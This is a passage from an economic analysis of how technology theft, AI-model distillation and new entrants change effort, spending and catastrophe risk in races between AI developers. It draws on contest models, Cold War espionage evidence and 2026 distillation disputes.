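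With full publication, the laboratories put 0.06% of their computing power into research instead of 50%, and the period lasts 69 months instead of 18. If only the contest disappears and each laboratory keeps its own separate frontier, they use 0.33%. These figures assume a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If the chance is 25%, the laboratories use 0.72% with full publication and 5.2% if only the contest disappears.

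Gan states that real releases fall short of this ideal. Laboratories keep some research private, and published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model omits. Releases also come after a lag, which gives the publisher a head start of the same length. With Gan's numbers, a six-month lag would multiply the publisher's odds against a rival by about 1.6.

A theft falls much further short, because it goes in only one direction. If all of a leader's work leaks to one rival, the leader cannot get ahead of that rival, but the rival can still get ahead of the leader. The leader may also have other competitors. In a level race between three laboratories under Gan's rule, leaking everything to one rival only halves what the leader gains from speed, because the leader can still pull away from the third laboratory. So Gan's result is a poor guide to how developers would respond to espionage,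 even on a large scale.

### A less valuable prize

Contestants compete for the difference between the payoff from winning and the payoff from losing. Theft can shrink that difference because a loser that can copy the winner's product is better off, and the winner earns less if the copy is sold. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, claimed in April 2026 that copying lets foreign developers release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A rival with such a model can undercut the leader's prices.

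In the lottery contest, effort and spending are both proportional to the prize. If a theft cuts the laggard's unit cost in the base example to the leader's level, the prize would have to fall by 60% to cancel the increase in effort, or by 36% to cancel the increase in spending. Under the logit rule, catching a leader who has a 71% chance of winning raises the gain from new work by only 21%, so a fall of about 18% in the prize is enough to cancel it.

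Governments may care more about power than about sales. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines the view that a state should race to build AI that at least matches the most competent humans at every mental task. Many who hold this view expect the winner to be able to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning would bring complete domination. Without it, they point out, losing is much less frightening, because the losers may eventually catch up.

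A simple game between two states illustrates the case for racing. A state gets 4 if it alone races, 3 if neither does, 2 if both do and 0 if only the other does. Racing is then the better choice whatever the other state does. Now suppose the loser can reliably copy the winner's system, so that a state gets 2.5 whenever exactly one of the two races. Not racing is now the better choice, since it yields 3 instead of 2.5 if the other state doesn't race, and 2.5 instead of 2 if it does. The numbers are arbitrary, but the order of the payoffs can plausibly change in this way if the loser has time to copy. A state that expects the winner to use its advantage at once would still see reason to race.

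### What espionage did for East Germany

The best evidence on how theft affects the thief's own research comes from East German espionage during the Cold War. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used the surviving records of East Germany's foreign intelligence service to study what its informants in the West sent back between 1970 and 1989. They estimate that without this espionage, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War.

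In their 2017 working paper, Glitz and Meyersson matched 189,725 pieces of information to 16 industries by keyword and compared the flow of information into each industry with later changes in the productivity gap. The spies might have concentrated on industries that were about to catch up anyway, so Glitz and Meyersson also estimated the effect using only the variation that came from informants already in place in 1970, and separately using what happened after productive informants stopped reporting. Both estimates were somewhat larger than the original.

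Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. Glitz and Meyersson conclude that espionage crowded out East Germany's own research, much as the thief in the lottery contest used stolen progress to save effort. The intelligence service estimated that it had saved the economy about 75 million marks in research spending. In the working paper's simulations, the lost research offset roughly a quarter of what espionage would otherwise have added to productivity.

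The evidence is weaker on patents than on productivity. Glitz and Meyersson did not repeat their informant-based checks for patents, and the patent result narrowly misses the usual standard of significance in a test suited to the small number of industries. Patents are also an awkward measure of research in a country that relied on stolen technology, because applying for one means disclosing the invention.

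Espionage helped most where East Germany was already close behind. In the quarter of cases with the smallest productivity gaps, a given amount of information narrowed the gap about six times as much as it did in the quarter with the second-largest gaps. It had no detectable effect where the gap was largest. East German engineers presumably needed to be nearly as advanced as their Western counterparts to use what the spies sent.

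The productivity gap in computers and electronics, a fast-moving industry, widened despite heavy espionage. The sector attracted far more spying than any other, but West German productivity there went from 376% above East Germany's in 1972 to 416% above it in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without espionage it would have been 562% above.

The patenting and productivity growth of West German companies did not change in response. This is weak evidence of how a leader in a race would behave, because companies in the two countries mostly sold in separate markets. Glitz and Meyersson note that the result could differ if the two sides competed for the same customers, as AI developers often do.

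### Copying between AI developers

The main allegations against AI developers in 2026 concerned distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but the disputes are about Chinese developers that distilled American models without permission. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents on the practice for an article The Straits Times ran as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. It reported that distillation is not illegal and can preserve selected skills in a smaller system that costs less to run. But distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and developers still need advanced computing power, so it gives a laggard less than stolen weights would.

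In February 2026, the American developer Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. By September, Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

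The NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation that month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and claimed that the copying dated back to at least late 2024, was at the core of these companies' development strategy, and had significantly reduced their development times and training costs.

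If the agencies are right, distillation both cuts a developer's unit costs and acts as a continuing leak, since the developer can return to copy the skills of each new model. The size of the leak is unclear, because the accusations come from competitors and their government, and the number of exchanges does not measure how much the answers improved anyone's model. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the model's design. Transformer wrote in July 2026 that Kimi K3 still lagged behind the leading American models but that China might be catching up. It added that nobody knew how much of the model's advanced ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' ingenuity.

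The American companies' efforts to block distillation give some evidence of its value. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. Reuters' unnamed sources said the model was late partly because safeguards against distillation had improved. Moonshot was more worried about computing power, after a new American rule restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centers. One source said Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it lost that access entirely.

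Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution drew a similar distinction in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). He expected blocking distillation to have an effect sooner, because developers use copied answers mainly to refine models they have already trained. Losing computing power would do more damage to the large training runs behind new flagship models. This is consistent with the calculation in which a thief with an eighth of the leader's computing power caught up and then fell behind again.

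A late release suggests slower progress, but not necessarily less effort. Z.AI and Moonshot may even have been doing more work of their own. In November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model, and claimed that a new design let it match models about three to four times its size. Moonshot tried to rent more computing power in Europe and planned to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors. If developers work harder when copying becomes more difficult, copying had been replacing some of their own research, as it seems to have done in East Germany. But the new chip rule arrived at about the same time as the safeguards began to work, and Moonshot's search for computing power is probably a response to the rule.

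## Closing the gap compared with adding rivals

Total effort in a lottery contest rises when a theft closes the gap by making an existing rival stronger, and also when another rival enters. The formulas for n contestants show which change raises it more. The thresholds below were calculated for this report from those formulas and are not a published result.

Suppose the prize is worth 1, the leader's unit cost is 1, and the laggard's is k > 1. The theft lowers the laggard's unit cost to 1 and does nothing else. A theft that mainly gives the laggard a head start, or that continues as a leak, can raise effort by less or even lower it, which would make adding rivals look better by comparison.

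### One more rival in a lottery contest

Total effort starts at 1/(1 + k) and total spending at 2k/(1 + k)². The theft raises both to 0.5. If the laggard instead stays as it is and one new rival enters with the same unit cost, k, the totals are

total effort = 2/(1 + 2k)

total spending = (8k − 2)/(2k + 1)²

So the theft adds more effort than the entrant if k is above 1.5, and more spending if k is above 2.5. Between those two values, the theft adds more effort but the entrant adds more spending. The table includes a second kind of entrant, one as strong as the leader.

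| Laggard's unit cost | Measure | Before | Theft closes the gap | Weak entrant | Strong entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | Total effort | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| 1.25 | Total spending | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2 | Total effort | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Total spending | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Total effort | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Total spending | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

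With a cost ratio of 4, a weak entrant adds very little because its effort mostly replaces the laggard's. The entrant supplies 0.025 units, but the original laggard cuts its effort from 0.040 to 0.025. The leader raises its effort slightly, from 0.160 to 0.173. It faces little more competition than before, as its chance of winning falls only from 80% to 78%.

When the ratio is only 1.25, the original two contestants are nearly level, so closing the remaining gap hardly changes their incentives. Adding a third contestant of similar strength does change them, because nobody then wins much more than a third of the time.

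The disagreement at a ratio of 2 comes from the cost of each unit of research. Both weak contestants pay 2 per unit, so their money buys little research. After the theft, contestants spend less in total, but all of their spending buys research at a lower cost per unit.

### How many entrants equal one theft

Adding one weak entrant changes total effort by as much as a partial theft that lowers the laggard's unit cost by 0.5. Two such entrants have the same effect as a cut of 2/3, three the same as a cut of 3/4, and m the same as a cut of m/(m + 1). However many enter, they change total effort by less than a cut of 1 would.

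Closing the gap lowers that cost by k − 1. So if k is 2 or more, adding entrants as weak as the laggard can never raise total effort as much as the theft does. At k = 1.75 it takes three added entrants to match the theft, and at k = 1.9 it takes nine. Total spending is easier to match. At k = 3, four added entrants bring it above 0.5, and matching it becomes impossible only when k exceeds about 3.4.

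A small improvement in an existing laggard can thus raise total effort as much as adding a new competitor. If the laggard's unit cost is 4, a theft that cuts it to 3.5 raises total effort by as much as a new rival with a cost of 4 would. To raise total spending by as much as that rival would, the theft would have to cut the laggard's cost to about 3.1.

An entrant as able as the leader, by contrast, always raises both totals at least as much as the theft does. If k is 2 or more, the entrant drives out the laggard, leaving a level contest between two, exactly as after the theft. If k is below 2, all three compete and both totals end up higher than after the theft. The same figures apply if the entrant is an outsider who has stolen the leader's technology, so when k is 2 or more, theft by an outsider and theft by the laggard produce the same totals.

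Most entrants would fall between the laggard and the leader in ability. If k is 2 or more, any entrant weaker than the leader raises total effort by less than the theft does. If k is 1.75, an entrant with a unit cost of 1.25 or less raises it by at least as much as the theft.

All this assumes that the leader had only one rival to begin with. Suppose instead that there are N developers, of which all but one have a unit cost of 1. The theft then adds more effort than a weak entrant if the laggard's cost is above

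1 + 1/(2(N − 1))

The threshold for total effort is 1.5 for two developers, 1.25 for three and about 1.17 for four. With three developers and a laggard's cost of 1.5, for example, the theft raises total effort from 0.57 to 0.67, while a weak entrant raises it only to 0.60. The threshold for spending also falls, from 2.5 with two developers to about 1.5 with three. A weak entrant has less effect on a race that already has several strong contestants.

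### Under other contest rules

The claim that no number of weak entrants can match the theft relies on constant unit costs. Suppose instead that x units of effort cost the leader x²/2 and the laggard k times as much. A newcomer's first units then cost almost nothing, so every newcomer supplies some effort, and enough of them will always outdo the theft. The thresholds for a single weak entrant rise to a cost ratio of 3 for effort and 10 for spending. At a ratio of 4, the theft raises total effort from 0.71 to 1.00, while one weak entrant raises it to 0.92 and two raise it above 1.00.

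In an all-pay auction, by contrast, adding an entrant as weak as the laggard does not raise total spending. However many weak rivals there are, the leader still expects a payoff of 1 − 1/k and the rivals still break even, so all the contestants together still spend 1/k of the prize. Closing the gap raises total spending to the full value of the prize.

Total effort in the all-pay auction can even fall slightly when the weak entrant arrives. At k = 4, it falls from 0.156 to 0.152 if the two weak contestants behave alike. The leader bids a little less and they bid a little more, but each unit of effort costs them four times as much as it costs the leader. An entrant stronger than the laggard does raise total effort, by as much as a theft that made the laggard as strong as the entrant, because only the leader and its best rival matter.

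The logit rule is kinder to entrants. One can compare how much all the contestants together gain from a little more progress, holding their standings fixed. By the earlier formula, p(1 − p) for each contestant, the gains of two level contestants sum to 0.5. If the leader's odds against the laggard are o to 1 and a second contestant as weak as the laggard enters, the three gains sum to

(4o + 2)/(o + 2)²

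This is larger than 0.5 when o is below 4, so a weak entrant adds more than the theft unless the leader had better than an 80% chance of winning. With odds of 2.5 to 1, the sum starts at 0.41 and rises to 0.50 with the theft or 0.59 with the entrant. With odds of 9 to 1, it starts at 0.18 and the entrant raises it only to 0.31. At those odds, it would take four weak entrants to add more than the theft.

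If costs rise with the square of effort, these sums are proportional to total effort. Total spending depends on the sum of the squared gains, and by that measure the theft already adds more at odds of about 2.3 to 1, because spreading work over three contestants avoids the most expensive units of effort. These figures ignore how the odds change once everyone has adjusted, so they show each event's initial effect, not where the contest settles.

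Under the logit rule that Gan fitted to AI development, reaching odds of 4 to 1 would take a head start of about 18 months, as long as the whole period that Gan models. With a shorter lead, adding one more weak laboratory would speed up that race more than a theft that closed the gap.

Closing a gap can also lower effort, as in Drugov and Ryvkin's example, where the distribution of luck was flat and a contestant's strength made the rival's work less effective. In that case, total effort would be higher with an entrant than with the theft even if the entrant left it unchanged.

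### Each rival's effort when more enter

Total effort can rise even though every contestant does less. Fang, Noe and Strack (2020), in *Turning Up the Heat*, studied contests between equally able people for whom each unit of effort costs more than the last. They proved that adding contestants, making the prizes more unequal, or merging several small contests into a large one always discourages effort. They suggest that a firm could get more effort from its employees by holding promotion contests within each division instead of one for the whole firm. Strack (2017), in an earlier summary with the same title, specifies that these are all-pay contests in which everyone knows everyone's abilities.

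The result is about the effort of each contestant, and the total can move the other way. Suppose equal contestants in an all-pay auction compete for a prize of 1 and pay x²/2 for x units of effort. With n of them, each supplies on average

2√2/(n + 1)

units. The average falls from 0.94 with two contestants to 0.71 with three, a drop of a quarter. Total effort nonetheless rises from 1.89 to 2.12, because there are half as many contestants again. Total spending stays at 1 throughout.

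In a race between AI developers, a rule under which every laboratory slows when another enters helps if the danger comes from the pace of the fastest laboratory, even if total research rises, but not if the danger comes from the number of people working on the technology. By contrast, closing the gap in a two-contestant lottery makes both the leader and the laggard work harder, so individual and total effort rise together.

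Fang and colleagues assume identical contestants, so their theorem covers only the effect of the number of contestants. It cannot show whether an entrant discourages a strong contestant less than it discourages a weak one, as happens in the lottery example with a cost ratio of 4.

### AI models that add developers

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could perform a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which makes it more likely to build AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. In their model, splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts more of the pool to speed and raises the risk of catastrophe when AGI arrives.

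They also find that each firm expects to gain from AGI on balance only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

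Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the industry is above or below the critical size. When there are few firms, more resources can make development safer because the firms put part of the extra resources into safety. Dziuda therefore suggested both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

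These results concern the number of firms and the resources available to them, not a gap between a leader and a laggard. A much simpler example of the same trade-off can cover both. Suppose a developer's chance of arriving first is its share of all the resources that go into speed. Its system causes a disaster with a probability equal to the fraction of its own resources that it put into speed. It earns 1 if it arrives first and avoids disaster, and nothing otherwise. A developer whose chance of arriving first is p then puts this fraction into speed:

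(1 − p)/(2 − p)

If equal developers share a fixed pool of resources, two of them put 33% of it into speed, three put in 40% and four put in 43%. This is the pattern Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues describe. The table instead starts with a leader that has 3 units of resources and a laggard that has 1, and treats a theft as tripling the laggard's resources.

| Developers' resources | Total put into speed | Chance of disaster |
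|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 (before) | 1.16 | 30% |
| 3 and 3 (theft) | 2.00 | 33% |
| 3, 1 and 1 (weak entrant) | 1.83 | 37% |
| 3, 3 and 1 (strong entrant) | 2.67 | 38% |

The theft speeds up development more than a weak entrant does, but the entrant adds more danger. Weak developers skimp most on safety because they have less chance of winning and so less to lose from a disaster. The theft makes the laggard stronger and more careful, which partly offsets the leader's reduced care. The entrant also makes the leader less careful, and it adds a second reckless rival.

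That ordering assumes that risk depends only on the fraction of resources spent on safety. If the amount mattered too, the theft would look safer still, because the former laggard would have more to spend. But a thief might get a capable system without the leader's knowledge of how to control it, and then its new resources would not make it more careful in the way the example assumes.

### Two, three and four laboratories

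Gan's model also varies only the number of laboratories, since they are all identical. The table shows how each laboratory's threshold for accepting another month of delay, and the resulting pace, change with that number. The prize in the table is worth three times what each laboratory would keep without winning.

| Laboratories | Reduction in danger needed per month of delay | Share of computing power for research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
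|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

With four laboratories, the share of computing power devoted to research reaches the model's maximum of 95%, because Gan reserves 5% for safety. A fifth laboratory doesn't raise the share further. Each laboratory brings its own computing power when it enters, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide up a fixed pool. The total computing power devoted to research therefore rises even faster than the share, from 0.22 times one laboratory's capacity with two laboratories to 1.5 times with three and 3.8 times with four.

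In Gan's model, every laboratory works harder when another enters, the opposite of what Fang and colleagues found. This is mainly because of how Gan counts danger. If all laboratories work at the same given pace, the industry's total danger doesn't depend on how many there are, so each one contributes half of it with two laboratories, a third with three and a quarter with four. Each laboratory weighs only the danger from its own work against its private gain from arriving sooner, so it has less reason to hold back when there are more laboratories.

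That private gain hardly changes with the number of laboratories. In Gan's formula, arriving a month earlier is worth about 2.5% of a laboratory's expected payoff with two laboratories, 2.8% with three and 2.7% with four. Multiplying these by the number of laboratories gives the thresholds in the table. The thresholds therefore rise mostly because each laboratory is responsible for a smaller share of the danger, and only slightly because competition for the prize is fiercer.

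Gan tests the alternative in which each new laboratory adds its own danger. The threshold is then 7.5% with two laboratories, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five, so each laboratory would race hardest when there are three and ease off slightly if a fourth entered. The total risk still rises with each addition from one laboratory to five, because there are more places where something can go wrong. There is no obvious reason for a laboratory's experiments to become less dangerous when another opens elsewhere, so this version seems the better guide to what an actual entrant would do. If so, Gan's result gives stronger support to the claim that extra laboratories add risk than to the claim that they make existing ones speed up.

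The laboratories are always evenly matched, so these figures do not show the effect of a theft. Going from two laboratories to three adds an equal rival, which in the lottery contest, too, raises total effort at least as much as closing the gap does. A newcomer with an eighth of the leader's computing power might have a much smaller effect.

### The leader's margin and the number of teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, journal version 2016) lets both the gap and the number of teams vary. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended; otherwise there is a disaster. A team earns 1 if its own AI works as intended, 1 − e if a rival's does,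 and 0 in a disaster, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind whose AI succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins, and only its lead over the second team matters. Writing Δ for that lead, the leader's safety level is

Δ/e

up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the second team could win by going just below 0.5. That would be worth almost 0.5 to it, against 0.4 from letting the leader win, so it would compete. At a safety level of 0.6, winning and letting the leader win are each worth 0.3 to the second team, and it has no reason to cut its safety further. The leader therefore stops there, with a 40% chance of disaster.

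If a theft halves the lead to 0.15, the chance of disaster rises to 70%. If it erases the lead, the two teams each cut precautions to get ahead of the other until neither takes any, and disaster is certain.

A new team matters in this setting only if it is stronger than the second team. If it ranks between the first and second teams, it narrows the lead. If it is well ahead of both, it can make the race safer, because its lead may be larger than the old one. For example, if the first two teams have capabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 and the new team has 0.9, the lead grows from 0.1 to 0.4.

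On average, more teams mean a smaller lead. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and µ, so the expected lead with n teams is µ/(n + 1). When µ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams, 75% with three and 80% with four. It approaches 100% only as the number of teams grows without limit, whereas a theft that erases the lead makes disaster certain immediately.

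Adding teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability. A strong team is then confident enough of winning to be careful, and with more teams the winner is more likely to be strong. With enmity at 0.5 and µ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3.0% to 1.3%. With µ at 1, where cutting corners affects the outcome more than capability does, the same increase raises the chance from 56% to 72%.

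A thief also learns how far the leader has got, and Armstrong and colleagues found that such knowledge can itself raise the risk of disaster. With two teams, enmity of 1 and µ at 2, the chance of disaster is 33% when teams know only their own capabilities and 42% when they also know each other's. If neither team knows even its own capability, both take full precautions. They did not analyze the case that a successful theft would create, in which the thief knows more about the leader than the leader knows about the thief.

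The teams choose only how much safety to give up, not how hard to work. The model therefore supports the view that a narrower lead makes a race more dangerous, but not that it leads the rivals to do more research.

### Models and experiments that vary only the gap

Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), follows one leader and one follower whose gap shrinks as knowledge spreads. If the leader advances at a speed of ν, the follower's own research advances at a, and a fraction δ of the gap, G, leaks away per unit of time, the gap changes at a rate of

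ν − a − δG

To keep its lead from shrinking, the leader must match the follower's own progress and also make up for whatever leaks. Suppose the follower advances by 1 a year through its own work, half the gap leaks each year, and the leader is 4 ahead. The leader must then advance by 3 a year to stay 4 ahead. If it slows to 2 a year, the gap shrinks toward 2 but never closes. If it slows to less than 1 a year, the follower eventually overtakes it.

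A wide gap is therefore harder to maintain, since more leaks from it. But the paper fixes both speeds in advance and doesn't let either side respond to the other, so it can show how fast a leak closes a gap but not whether closing the gap makes anyone try harder.

In Fudenberg and Koh's work on pacing, the two firms do respond, and a follower that draws level can make both slow down, but no third firm can enter. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) varies neither the gap nor the number of firms, because it starts with two identical firms that advance at the same speed until one stops for good. Fudenberg and Koh note that one of their results, an upper limit on how far the race goes when firms see each other stop, extends to more than two firms.

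The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han is also about position. Every participant had exactly one rival, so it did not compare a closer rival with an additional one. The repetition with language models varied the number of players, but this had no consistent effect.

Copying can also make rivals' technologies more alike, whether or not it narrows the gap between them. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms whose technologies are more closely correlated are more likely to rush to deploy AI systems that may be unsafe. A laggard that runs a model stolen from the leader has technology very close to the leader's, but an entrant that built its own model might not.

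Choi and colleagues also find that firms may delay entry to learn from their rivals' experience without risk. In the lottery calculation, the new rival starts work at once. If it instead waits to see what happens to the others, it adds nothing to the race in the meantime, while a laggard that has just stolen the leader's technology is already competing.
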